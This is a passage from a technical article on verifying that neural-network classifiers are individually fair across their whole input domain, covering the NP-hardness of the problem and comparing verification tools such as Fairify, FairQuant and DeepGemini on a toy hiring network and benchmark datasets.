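Even an infinite domain can be easy to check, however, if the classifier is simple. Suppose a lender approves everyone for whom r + vs is above 0, where r is a weighted sum of the non-sensitive features, v is a positive weight, and s is 0 or 1. Changing s then changes the decision exactly when

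−v < r ≤ 0.

On a box of real values, r takes every value between its minimum and its maximum. It is lowest when each feature with a positive weight has its lowest value and each feature with a negative weight has its highest, and it is highest when these are reversed. With 20 features, a few dozen multiplications are enough to determine whether r can enter the band, and so whether the classifier is fair on its domain.

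### Comparing two runs

For one applicant, the check reduces to a question about single runs of the network. Once the hiring network has returned "hire" for a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, it is fair at her input only if its score for the man is also above 0. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, describe the same advantage in robustness checks, where a fixed input supplies a known class to compare with. Over the whole domain, x can vary, so there is no known class.

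Individual fairness is a hyperproperty, the computer science term for a requirement that relates several runs of a program. No test that checks runs one at a time can replace it. For example, suppose network A approves every job applicant, network B approves none, and network C approves all women and no men. A and B are fair. Every run of C is also a run of A if the applicant is a woman, or of B if the applicant is a man. A test that accepts every run of A and B must therefore accept C, which is unfair at every input.

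The usual solution is to place two copies of the network side by side. Khedr and Shoukry call the result a product network. It outputs 1 if the two copies choose different classes and 0 if they agree, so fairness on the domain becomes an ordinary requirement that one larger network always outputs 0. Athavale and colleagues use the same idea and call it "self-composition".

Under the exact definition, both copies receive the same x, so the product of the hiring network needs only one extra input, the second gender. Under a definition with a tolerance, each copy needs its own x. In either case, the number of neurons doubles.

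### Neurons that switch on and off

A ReLU neuron is either on or off, so two copies of the hiring network, with four hidden neurons in total, have 2⁴ = 16 possible on/off combinations. Only three occur, because the first neuron is always on in both copies, and the second can't be on for a woman and off for a man with the same x. The sum inside the second neuron is always 0.7 higher for the man.

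| Second neuron, woman | Second neuron, man | Pairs | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 2 | 0 |
| off | on | 9 | 1 |
| on | on | 19 | 5 |

Within each row, both scores are plain weighted sums. If the features are real-valued, a computer can quickly search a row for violations by solving linear programs. But there may be too many rows to search them all. Biswas and Rajan point out that n neurons can divide the problem into 2ⁿ branches. Two of the Adult networks in their benchmark have 24 hidden neurons each, so a pair of copies of either network has up to 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 281 trillion. Checking them all at a thousand a second would take roughly 8,900 years.

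This is an upper limit, and networks with one hidden layer often have a smaller one. Each neuron switches on at a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses the fact that m such boundaries divide a space with d features into at most about mᵈ regions. For a network with 100 neurons and two non-sensitive features, the exact limit for two copies is 20,101 regions, far below 2²⁰⁰. The limit grows with the number of features, reaching about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ with 12 non-sensitive features, as in one of the Adult networks.

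The two copies of the nine-neuron credit network have at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of neuron states, so checking those is far more promising than checking 435 trillion people.

### A proof that the problem is NP-hard

A clever method can skip many combinations, but probably no method is fast for every network, because deciding whether a network is fair on its domain is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right evidence. "Fast" and "quickly" here refer to polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

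The proof starts from 3SAT, an NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", each with three different variables. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows how to encode such a formula in a ReLU network, and the proof uses a variation on that construction.

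Give the network one feature xᵢ for each variable, with values from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", add the neuron

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

When the features are all 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For a variable with "not" in front, replace xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ. If there are k clauses, let

g(x) = 1 − (sum of the clause neurons) − k × (sum of min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) over all features).

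The last term is a penalty for values between 0 and 1. Without it, setting every feature to 0.5 would switch off all the clause neurons, whatever the formula. ReLU neurons can compute it, because for values from 0 to 1

min(z, 1 − z) = 0.5 − ReLU(z − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z).

If some choice satisfies the formula, g is 1 there. Conversely, suppose g is positive at some x. Rounding every feature to the nearer of 0 and 1 moves xᵢ by min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). This raises the sum of the k clause neurons by at most k times the total movement and lowers the penalty by exactly k times the total movement, so g doesn't decrease and is still positive. With all features at 0 or 1, g equals 1 minus the number of failed clauses, so no clause fails. Therefore g is positive somewhere exactly when the formula has a solution.

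The second step turns this into a question about fairness. Take any ReLU network g that never exceeds a positive number M, let s be 0 or 1, and define

f(x, s) = ReLU(g(x) − M(1 − s)),

where an output above 0 means "hire".

- If s = 0, the expression inside ReLU is g(x) − M, which is never positive, so nobody gets the job.
- If s = 1, the output is ReLU(g(x)), so applicants get the job exactly when g(x) is positive.

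The two decisions differ exactly when g(x) > 0, so f is fair on its domain if and only if g is never positive. For the 3SAT network, M = 1. A fast test of domain fairness would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, because we could build f from the formula and test whether it is fair.

Bollig's example formula has the clauses "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", "not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃" and "not X₂ or X₃ or X₄". Setting X₂ and X₃ to true and the others to false satisfies all three, so g is 1 at that input. A man with these features scores 1 and gets the job, while a woman with the same features scores 0 and doesn't. If all four variables are false, the first clause fails, so g is 0 and neither gets the job. Finding a violating pair therefore means finding values that satisfy the formula.

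### What the proof does and does not rule out

A violating pair is a short proof that a network is unfair, but no known kind of proof of fairness is always this short. If the features are real-valued, the numbers in the pair might have too many digits to write down. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this in a related problem by recording which neurons are on and then solving a linear program. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete.

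NP-hardness does not by itself mean that a method needs exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this for 3SAT, but Aaronson (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a faster algorithm in October 2026, refuting the hypothesis.

The proof also concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier to verify. The number of neurons alone doesn't reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. Zhang and Sun certified an Adult network with 124 hidden neurons and tiny random weights, but for a trained network of the same size, the same verifier finished only a small part of the domain.

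The worst case remains even when the domain is small, because rescaling the features fits the 3SAT construction into any box whose sides have positive length. Froese and colleagues prove more generally that a basic verification problem is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any set of inputs that contains a region with positive volume, however small.

Removing all ReLU neurons helps if the features are real-valued, as the lender's weighted sum showed. Whole-number features can make even a weighted sum hard to check. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1, the weights and a target t are whole numbers, r is the sum of the weights whose features are 1, minus t, and v is 1. The only value r can take in the band −1 < r ≤ 0 is then 0, so the classifier is unfair exactly when some of the weights add up to t. Checking this is the subset sum problem, which is also NP-hard, although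 it is easy if the weights are small.

A check at one input can be hard for the same reason as a check of the whole domain. It takes two runs of the network if gender is the only sensitive feature, but more than a billion if there are 30 sensitive yes-or-no features. If every feature is sensitive, everybody has the same, empty x, so fairness at one input is the same as fairness on the domain, and the NP-hardness proof applies to both. Real checks rarely come close to this extreme, because x usually contains most of the features, and a local check takes little compute because it holds them all fixed.

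### Why robustness verifiers do not transfer

Many verifiers exist for robustness. They take one input and a radius, then try to prove that every input within the radius gets the same class. Robustness looks similar to fairness, since both require the decision to stay the same under certain changes to the input.

In the hiring network, a woman with an interview score of 2 and three years of experience gets the job, and so does a man with the same score and experience. Gender differs by 1 between them, so a robustness check needs a radius of at least 1 to include him. If the same radius applies to every feature, it also includes a man with an interview score of 1, who doesn't get the job. The check then fails, although the network is fair at her input. Some verifiers avoid this problem by accepting a separate range for each feature, so gender can vary while the interview score and experience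 stay fixed.

That doesn't help with the whole domain, where the interview score and experience must vary too. Kim and colleagues explain that a radius large enough to cover the domain would require the network to give everybody the same class. Even the gender-blind employer with a cutoff of 3 would fail this test.

Running many small robustness checks around known people isn't enough either. Suppose a credit dataset has 1,000 records and 19 non-sensitive features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A region that extends 0.1 either way from a record in each feature covers at most 0.2¹⁹ of the domain, so all 1,000 regions together cover at most one part in 19 billion. Adding regions until they fill the domain doesn't work, because any region that straddles the employer's cutoff fails the check, however small it is.

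The algorithms inside these verifiers are still useful for answering a different question. Kim and colleagues gave a robustness verifier two joined copies of a network, one for each group, and it found violating pairs within seconds.

### Why training rarely produces a fair domain

Fairness on a continuous domain usually requires exact equality somewhere in the network, and training rarely produces exact equality. A classifier with one weight shows why. Let x run from −1 to 1, let s be −1 for women and 1 for men, and let

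score = x + vs,

where a score above 0 means "hire". If v is positive, men get the job when x is above −v and women when x is above v. Every x between the two cutoffs belongs to a violating pair. A negative v reverses the advantage. Only v = 0 makes the classifier fair on the domain.

The smaller v is, the harder the violations are to find. If v is between −1 and 1, the unfair share of the domain is |v|. With v = 0.001, one input in a thousand is unfair, and a test of 1,000 uniformly random inputs misses all the violations with probability

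0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

So more than a third of such tests would report a fairness rate of 100% for a classifier that is unfair on its domain.

If the training labels favour men, the most accurate v will usually be positive. But even perfectly balanced data don't make v exactly 0. Suppose the data contain every x twice, once for a woman and once for a man, with the same label. Under the standard training loss for a two-class network, the slope of the loss in v for each such pair is

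σ(x + v) − σ(x − v),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The label has cancelled out, and the slope has the same sign as v, so training always pushes v towards 0. If x is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step removes about 2.3% of what is left. Going from 0.5 to 0.001 takes around 270 steps. More steps make v smaller still, but in exact arithmetic it never reaches 0. This may be part of the reason why every network that Urban and colleagues trained on age-balanced credit data was still unfair somewhere.

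Larger networks have more ways to be fair, because gender can affect the score as long as it doesn't affect the decision. At the cutoff, however, gender can't affect the score either. Suppose a ReLU network is fair on a continuous domain and accepts some applicants but rejects others. Then there is some x with both accepted and rejected applicants arbitrarily close to it. Because the network is fair, this is true for both women and men. A ReLU network's score is continuous, so at that x it must be exactly 0 for both. The same holds at every point along the cutoff, so the weights must make the two scores equal at all of them, which ordinary training doesn't optimize for.

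When features take only whole-number values, a classifier can be fair even if the sensitive feature has a small effect on the score. If x can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, the one-weight classifier is fair for any v between −0.5 and 0.5. But this margin shrinks as the number of feature combinations grows. The credit network's 435 trillion individuals form about 217 trillion pairs. If a weighted sum gave each pair a different value of x, spaced evenly between −10 and 10, neighbouring values would be less than 10⁻¹³ apart, so even a tiny effect of the sensitive feature could move somebody across the threshold.

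Evidence from trained networks is consistent with this. Kim and colleagues found violating pairs in all 32 networks they checked, including one for which they certified 99.80% of the domain as fair.

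## Methods that check a whole domain

Most tools that check a whole domain search the product network, which is two copies of the classifier side by side. Because they search it differently, their results don't all mean the same thing.

### The product network

Khedr and Shoukry build the product by placing the weights of the two copies in separate blocks with zeros between them, so that neither copy affects the other. They then add an output that signals disagreement. If the two classes are c and c′, each 0 or 1, this output is

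|c − c′| = ReLU(c − c′) + ReLU(c′ − c).

For an applicant to the hiring network with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, the copies score 0.12 and −0.48. The classes are 1 and 0, so the output is 1.

The class jumps from one value to another as the score changes, and ReLU neurons can't reproduce that jump exactly. Other tools therefore leave out the extra output and search directly for two scores that lead to different classes.

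Khedr and Shoukry use a verifier called PeregriNN. It first replaces each ReLU that could be on or off with a looser linear condition. Let z be the sum inside the hiring network's second neuron for a woman. Over the whole domain z runs from −1 to 1.8, and the neuron's output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 0.643(z + 1).

These conditions describe a triangle that contains the true ReLU curve (0.643 is 1.8/2.8). If the loosened problem has no violating pair, neither does the real network, but a violating pair found in the loosened problem may be a false alarm. For a woman with an interview score of 1 and no experience, z is −0.2, so the neuron is off and her score is 0.40. The triangle allows h to be as high as 0.51, which would lower her score to −0.11, so she would not get the job. PeregriNN then tightens the approximation until it finds a real violation or rules one out. It always reaches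 an answer if given enough time.

The method certified 1.77% of the regions for Adult, 14.81% for German Credit, 34.16% for Law School and 47.22% for Compas, where each region is one combination of categorical values. These figures are for ordinarily trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons, under the exact definition of fairness. The German Credit percentages in the paper are all multiples of 1/81, and the Compas figure is 17/36, so these two results apparently come from only 81 and 36 regions. One region more or less would change the German Credit figure by 1.2 percentage points.

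### Fairify

Fairify, by Biswas and Rajan, writes the search for a violating pair as a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula mixing logic and arithmetic has a solution. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) For the hiring network, the formula would require all of the following:

- 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5, with the same x₁ and x₂ in both copies
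- s ≠ s′
- the scores y and y′ that the network's weights give for these inputs
- either y < 0 and y′ > 0, or y > 0 and y′ < 0.

An interview score of 1 with three years of experience is one solution. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is fair on the domain, apart from possible ties at exactly 0.

The solver was too slow on its own. Biswas and Rajan ran it for up to 30 hours on each of 25 networks, and it reached an answer for only one, an Adult network with 24 hidden neurons. Dividing the domain into regions gave the same result, because the solver still had to analyze the full network for each region.

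Fairify therefore divides the domain and also simplifies the network in each region. It cuts every feature with a wide range into shorter intervals, which gives 510 regions for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult. Within a region, it looks for neurons that are off for every input. In the hiring network, take applicants with an interview score of 4 or 5 and no experience. The sum inside the second neuron is at most

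−0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = −0.1,

so the neuron always outputs 0, and Fairify can delete it without changing anybody's decision. If a neuron is always on, Fairify keeps it but drops its ReLU, which leaves a plain weighted sum. On average, this pruning removed between 11% and 96% of a network's neurons, depending on the network.

The solver then gets 100 seconds for the region. If that isn't enough, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed off in 1,000 simulated inputs and seem unlikely to matter, and the solver gets another 100 seconds. This second kind of pruning can change decisions, so a proof then applies only to the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead of the original, and measured no loss of accuracy. The extra step produced an answer in about a fifth of the cases where Fairify tried it.

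With 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violating pairs in 19 of the 25 networks, left six undecided and certified none. With an hour and smaller regions, it found violating pairs in three of those six. Fairify settled all 510 regions for one Bank Marketing network, but for an Adult network with 200 hidden neurons it tried eight of the 16,000 regions in the first 30 minutes and settled none. At 100 seconds each, all 16,000 would take more than 18 days.

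The lack of certificates may be due to the networks rather than the tool, since a correct verifier can't certify an unfair network. Kim and colleagues later found violating pairs in all 25 networks, although they tested German Credit for age instead of sex and Adult for gender instead of race.

Before trusting a certificate from Fairify, users should check that it did not split the range of a sensitive feature. As printed, its algorithm splits every feature whose range exceeds the chosen maximum, including sensitive features, unless the feature has a tolerance. If age in years were the sensitive feature and the maximum were 10, a 30-year-old and an otherwise identical 60-year-old would end up in different regions, and Fairify would never compare them. The published results avoid this problem because their sensitive features have at most five values.

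### FairQuant on the hiring network

FairQuant, by Kim and colleagues, uses interval analysis. For each region, it calculates one range that is certain to contain the scores of all the women in the region, and another that is certain to contain the scores of all the men. If both ranges are above 0, or both are below 0, the region is fair. If one is above 0 and the other below, the region is unfair throughout. Otherwise the region is undecided, and FairQuant splits it in two and repeats the analysis on each half.

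It begins with the whole domain. The sum inside the first neuron runs from 2 to 16 for women and from 2.5 to 16.5 for men, so this neuron is always on. The sum z inside the second neuron runs from −1 to 1.8 for women and from −0.3 to 2.5 for men, so this neuron can be on or off. FairQuant encloses its output between two parallel lines. For women these are

0.643z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.643z + 0.643.

Substituting z = −0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ and adding the contribution of the first neuron gives bounds on a woman's score:

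0.528x₁ − 0.017x₂ − 0.643 ≤ score ≤ 0.528x₁ − 0.017x₂.

The lower bound is smallest at an interview score of 1 with five years of experience, and the upper bound is largest at a score of 5 with no experience. Women's scores therefore lie in [−0.2, 2.64]. The same calculation for men gives [−0.8, 2.368].

Keeping x₁ and x₂ in the formulas makes the ranges much narrower. If FairQuant used only each neuron's smallest and largest outputs, it would combine the first neuron's lowest output with the second's highest, even though no applicant produces both, and the range for women would be [−1.4, 3.2].

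Both ranges contain 0, so the domain is undecided. Better bounds wouldn't change that, because the true scores run from −0.20 to 2.52 for women and from −0.80 to 2.24 for men. Each gender therefore includes people who get the job and people who don't, and only splitting the domain can separate them.

FairQuant multiplies the greatest effect that one unit of each feature can have on the score by the width of that feature's range, then splits the feature with the largest product. The product is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so FairQuant splits the interview scores into 1 to 3 and 4 to 5.

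For scores of 4 and 5, the new ranges are [1.49, 2.65] for women and [1.0, 2.36] for men. All of these people get the job, so FairQuant certifies the region, which contains 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. It then splits off the region with an interview score of 3 and certifies it, which covers another 20% of the pairs. Kim and colleagues end their example there, but the same calculation can settle almost all of the remaining pairs.

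| Interview score | Experience | Women's range | Men's range | Result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 0–5 years | 1.49 to 2.65 | 1.00 to 2.36 | Fair | 12 |
| 3 | 0–5 years | 1.00 to 1.62 | 0.40 to 1.20 | Fair | 6 |
| 2 | 0–3 years | 0.72 to 1.07 | 0.12 to 0.60 | Fair | 4 |
| 2 | 4–5 years | 0.40 to 0.56 | −0.20 to −0.04 | Unfair throughout | 2 |
| 1 | 4–5 years | −0.20 to −0.04 | −0.80 to −0.64 | Fair | 2 |
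| 1 | 1–3 years | 0.12 to 0.44 | −0.48 to −0.16 | Unfair throughout | 3 |
| 1 | 0 years | 0.40 | 0.00 | Undecided | 1 |

This certifies 24 pairs as fair and proves five unfair. The last pair stays undecided because the man's score is exactly 0, and FairQuant's rules require every score to be above or below 0. The region contains only that pair, so FairQuant cannot split it further.

### FairQuant on trained networks

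In a large domain, FairQuant can't keep splitting until every region is decided. After 15 splits, when a region covers about 1/33,000 of the domain, FairQuant starts testing up to ten random inputs in each undecided region. If it finds a violating pair, it counts one counterexample, leaves the region undecided and moves on. After 20 splits, it stops splitting a region even if it hasn't found a violating pair there.

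Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant and Fairify on the 25 networks from Biswas and Rajan's benchmark and seven new ones for Compas. FairQuant found violating pairs in all 32, and Fairify found them in 20.

| Dataset (sensitive feature) | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing (age) | 8 | 18–300 | 0.98–77.25% | 83.65–96.44% | 0.4–71 seconds |
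| German Credit (age) | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99.00% | 32.67–99.80% | 0.3–32 seconds |
| Adult (gender) | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.64% | 19.12–91.13% | 0.9 seconds–8 minutes |
| Compas (race) | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80.00% | 97.27–98.23% | 0.01–101 seconds |

The number of features seems to affect FairQuant's results more than the number of neurons. The largest Compas network has 10,000 hidden neurons but only six features, and FairQuant decided practically the whole domain in 101 seconds. On an Adult network with 200 hidden neurons and 13 features, it took eight minutes and left 75.20% of the domain undecided. Twenty splits can cut each feature's range about three times when there are six features, but with 13, some ranges may not be cut even twice. Compas was also the only dataset for which FairQuant proved any region unfair throughout.

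A network may have a high certified share simply because it gives nearly everybody the same class. The two German Credit networks with the highest shares, 99.65% and 99.80%, have accuracies of 70.67% and 69.33%. About 70% of the people in German Credit are good risks, so a network that always predicted "good risk" would be about as accurate. Kim and colleagues don't report how often each network predicts each class, which would show whether these two networks give nearly everybody the same class.

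The comparison puts Fairify at some disadvantage. It ran out of memory on the two largest Compas networks, but the computer had only 4 GB, compared with 32 GB in Biswas and Rajan's experiments. Fairify also wasn't designed to measure shares of a domain, so Kim and colleagues calculated its percentages from the number of regions it certified. Still, FairQuant finished in seconds on many networks where Fairify had made little progress after half an hour, and the shortage of memory does not explain that difference.

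### Bounding the largest score difference

Benussi and colleagues ask a different question: how far apart can the scores of two similar people be? They calculate an upper limit on

δ_max = the largest value of |f(x′) − f(x″)| for any similar pair x′ and x″,

where f is the network's score. They turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which maximises a quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers.

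The whole-number variables represent neurons that switch on and off. Suppose the sum z inside a neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A standard encoding adds a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and requires

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a is 1, these conditions force h = z, and if a is 0, they force h = 0, so the program describes the ReLU exactly. Benussi and colleagues use a more general encoding that also covers curved activation functions such as the sigmoid. It encloses the curve between short line segments, and more segments make the limit tighter.

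In the hiring network, the woman's score minus the man's is h₂′ − h₂ − 0.1, where h₂′ is the second neuron's output for the man and h₂ its output for the woman. The solver first lets each variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the conditions back into PeregriNN's triangle and gives an upper limit of about 0.79 on the difference. The solver then handles the cases where the man's second neuron is on and off separately, which lowers the limit to 0.6. A man and a woman who both have an interview score of 1 and three years of experience reach this limit, so the largest difference is 0.6.

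By comparison, FairQuant's two ranges for the whole domain would allow a difference of 3.44, from −0.8 to 2.64. FairQuant calculates the ranges separately, so the lowest-scoring man and the highest-scoring woman may have different interview scores or experience. The MILP requires the man and woman to have the same interview score and experience. It can also use more complicated measures of similarity, including ones learnt from data.

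The solver can stop at any time and still give valid upper and lower bounds, which is useful because an exact answer may take exponential time. Benussi and colleagues stopped each run after 180 seconds. Their main experiments used networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, and they also report certificates for networks with up to thousands of neurons.

Deeper networks tended to have smaller certified score differences, whereas researchers usually find the opposite for robustness. The networks never received the sensitive features, and Benussi and colleagues suggest that deeper ones may depend less on the exact value of any single feature.

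Such a limit doesn't guarantee that both inputs in a pair get the same class. The hiring network's limit of 0.6 holds for its six violating pairs as well as the 24 fair ones.

### Libra and DeepGemini

Libra, a tool that Urban and colleagues introduced in 2019, works backwards from each class to the non-sensitive values that can lead to it, then checks whether these sets overlap. It doesn't use a product network. The backward step takes a lot of computation when many neurons could be either on or off, so Libra first divides the domain into regions where few neurons are uncertain. The user sets how many uncertain neurons to allow and the smallest region to try. Libra leaves out any region that still has too many uncertain neurons at the smallest size.

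Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a credit network that has four hidden neurons and two inputs, the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1. They allow two uncertain neurons and a smallest width of 0.25. Libra splits the amounts at 0.5 and then at 0.75, and leaves amounts above 0.75 unchecked. In the rest of the domain, it finds that age can change the decision for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75. Therefore, 54% of the domain is fair, 21% is unfair and 25% is unchecked. The user can check the remaining part later with more computing time.

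Different processors can handle different groups of regions in parallel, but the preliminary division remains slow. According to Kim and colleagues, it takes several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons.

DeepGemini, by Xie and colleagues, again uses two copies of the network that share their non-sensitive inputs. It passes them to Marabou, an SMT solver designed for neural networks. If Marabou certifies a region as fair, DeepGemini adds the region to its fairness score, the share of the domain proved fair so far. Otherwise, DeepGemini splits the region and puts both halves at the end of a queue. The score can only rise, so whenever the user stops, it is a valid lower bound on the share of the domain that is fair.

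Xie and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which feature to split, including some that estimate which feature most influences the output. None was best in every case, and choosing at random often worked as well as the others, so they recommend trying random choice first.

On Compas networks with five hidden layers, DeepGemini certified an average of 51.48% of the domain in 30 minutes, compared with 26.79% for Libra. Libra couldn't finish analyzing a network with 150 hidden neurons in that time. However, Libra ran with its default settings, including a smallest width of 0.25. Finer settings would have let it examine more of the domain but would have required more computation.

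DeepGemini also shows that a complete certificate is possible for an ordinarily trained network if the domain is narrow enough. In domains limited to people with a house or to women under 25, it certified 43 of the 60 networks trained on unbiased data and six of the 60 trained on biased data. These networks have four hidden layers with 10 to 30 neurons each. Running time rose steeply with network size. For the Compas networks trained on unbiased data, it averaged 0.16 seconds with 10 neurons per layer and 213 seconds with 30.

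### General verifiers since FairQuant

Ma and colleagues (May 2026) present these tools as a sequence in which DeepGemini was limited in scale, Fairify then split the problem into smaller ones and pruned the networks, and FairQuant then made the analysis faster and reported percentages. Meanwhile, verifiers for other properties have become much stronger.

The leading one is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Like FairQuant, it calculates linear bounds on the output and splits undecided regions. But it runs on graphics processors and, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), can handle tens of thousands of regions at once.

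In an earlier version of this approach, Kim and colleagues ran a robustness verifier on two joined copies of a network. It found violating pairs quickly but didn't measure how much of the domain was fair. This limitation seems to come mostly from how they used the verifier, though they attribute it to the verifier itself. DeepGemini computes percentages by running an ordinary verifier on one region at a time, and the same method should work with α,β-CROWN.

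Stating the problem has also become easier. The existing verifiers that Biswas and Rajan tried in 2022 accepted only properties with a single network input. The first version of the competition's specification language couldn't describe a property that involves running the same network twice, but the second version, released in 2026, can.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the search itself to properties that compare several runs. Its tool, SABRE, splits on "relational neurons", which concern several runs together, instead of on the neurons of each run separately. This could help with the hiring network, where the second neuron is never on for a woman while off for the man with the same x. A search that treats the neuron's states in the two runs as unrelated wastes time on that case.

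Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems from aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition, not on decisions about people. Newer verifiers may well improve on FairQuant's percentages, especially for Adult, but results from image networks don't show by how much. Other recent work concerns different kinds of fairness. For example, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2025 method that splits the domain to bound the rates used in group fairness.

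The 2026 competition also introduced a stricter test for counterexamples. The input must satisfy the specification exactly, and a standard program then runs the network on it. If the output violates the property only when an error of up to 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't refute another tool's proof. In a fairness check, this test would separate pairs that clearly violate fairness from pairs in which one person's score is almost exactly at the threshold. Ladner and colleagues add that such borderline cases can still change with the software that runs the network.

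### Reading a verifier's report

Kim and colleagues tested GC-3, the German Credit network with nine hidden neurons, with both Fairify and FairQuant, using age as the sensitive feature. The two tools' reports looked very different.

| Result for GC-3 | Tool | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| 194 violating pairs | Fairify | 194 of 201 regions contain at least one |
| 2.98% certified | Fairify | Six of 201 regions contain none |
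| 25,963 counterexamples | FairQuant | Random tries found a violation in this many small regions |
| 58.44% certified | FairQuant | The certified regions make up this share of the domain |
| 0% falsified | FairQuant | No region was proved unfair throughout |

The certified shares of 2.98% and 58.44% are compatible because Fairify stops analyzing a region once it finds one violating pair, even if everyone else in the region is treated fairly. FairQuant splits such a region further and can certify its fair parts. Each tool counts at most one violating pair per region, so the counts of 194 and 25,963 depend on how finely the tool divides the domain and are not the total numbers of violating pairs.

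The percentage of regions that a verifier certifies can therefore change without any change in the network. If the verifier treats the hiring network's domain as a single region, it certifies 0%. With five regions, one for each interview score, it certifies three, or 60%. With 30 regions, one for each pair, it certifies 80%.

"Falsified" is just as ambiguous. GC-3 is falsified in the usual sense, because it has at least one violating pair, but 0% of its domain is falsified in Kim and colleagues' sense. A reader who saw only the 0% might think that the verifier had found no unfairness. Biswas and Rajan's "coverage" can also mislead. When they tested GC-3 for fairness by sex instead of age, coverage was 100%, but that only means that Fairify settled all 201 regions, and it found violating pairs in 195 of them.

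A region's share of the domain can be calculated in two ways. Kim and colleagues count the hiring region with interview scores of 4 and 5 as 40% of the domain, because it contains 12 of the 30 pairs. But the formula in their printed algorithm multiplies the widths of the ranges. The scores in this region span a width of 1, and the full range of scores has a width of 4, so the formula gives 25%. The difference is small for features with many possible values, but it can be large for a feature with only a few categories.

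These percentages are shares of an input domain, whereas a test-set fairness rate estimates a share of real people. For the hiring network, the test-set rate would be 100% if every applicant had an interview score of 3 or more, even though the network is fair on only 80% of the pairs in its domain. The test-set rate can also be lower than the domain percentage, if most applicants belong to the small part of a domain that a verifier couldn't certify.

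## Making a classifier fair on its whole domain

A classifier is exactly fair on its whole domain when the class it predicts depends on x alone. A developer can guarantee this by building a classifier that never uses the applicant's own value of s. This doesn't require proving anything about the trained network's weights. The developer can remove s before training, fix it at one value when the network makes a prediction, or average the scores over all values of s.

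### Removing, fixing or averaging the sensitive feature

Removing s means training a new network that has no input for it. Fixing and averaging work with the network the developer already has. If the employer enters every applicant as female, the hiring network says "hire" for 28 of the 30 combinations of interview score and experience. If everyone goes in as male, it does so for 22. Averaging replaces the score with

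average score(x) = sum over s of π(s) × score(x, s),

where the weights π(s) add up to 1 and are the same for every applicant. With equal weights, an applicant with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience gets (0.12 − 0.48)/2 = −0.18, so the employer refuses both the woman and the man. The table shows all six pairs that violated fairness before.

| Interview score | Experience | Woman's score | Man's score | Average | Decision for both |
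|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 years | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | hire |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.44 | −0.16 | 0.14 | hire |
| 1 | 2 years | 0.28 | −0.32 | −0.02 | refuse |
| 1 | 3 years | 0.12 | −0.48 | −0.18 | refuse |
| 2 | 4 years | 0.56 | −0.04 | 0.26 | hire |
| 2 | 5 years | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 | hire |

In the other 24 pairs, both scores were already on the same side of 0, so averaging doesn't change those decisions. For the pair with three years of experience, the decision depends on the weights. If the male score has weight w, both applicants get 0.12 − 0.6w, which is positive when w is below 0.2. An employer who took the weights from an applicant pool with 10% men would hire both. All these versions are fair on the domain, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any of them.

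The guarantee holds for a network of any size without a verifier, as long as the software ignores the applicant's own s. Averaging takes one run of the network per sensitive value, which means 90 runs for the Adult network because it has 90 combinations.

The test-set fairness rate limits how much fixing s can lower accuracy. An ordinary Adult network was fair at 96.36% of test records with respect to gender. Fixing gender can't change the decision at any of those records, so it changes at most 3.64% of decisions and lowers accuracy by at most 3.64 percentage points. For the Law School network, which was fair at only 25.60% of records, this limit is too loose to be useful.

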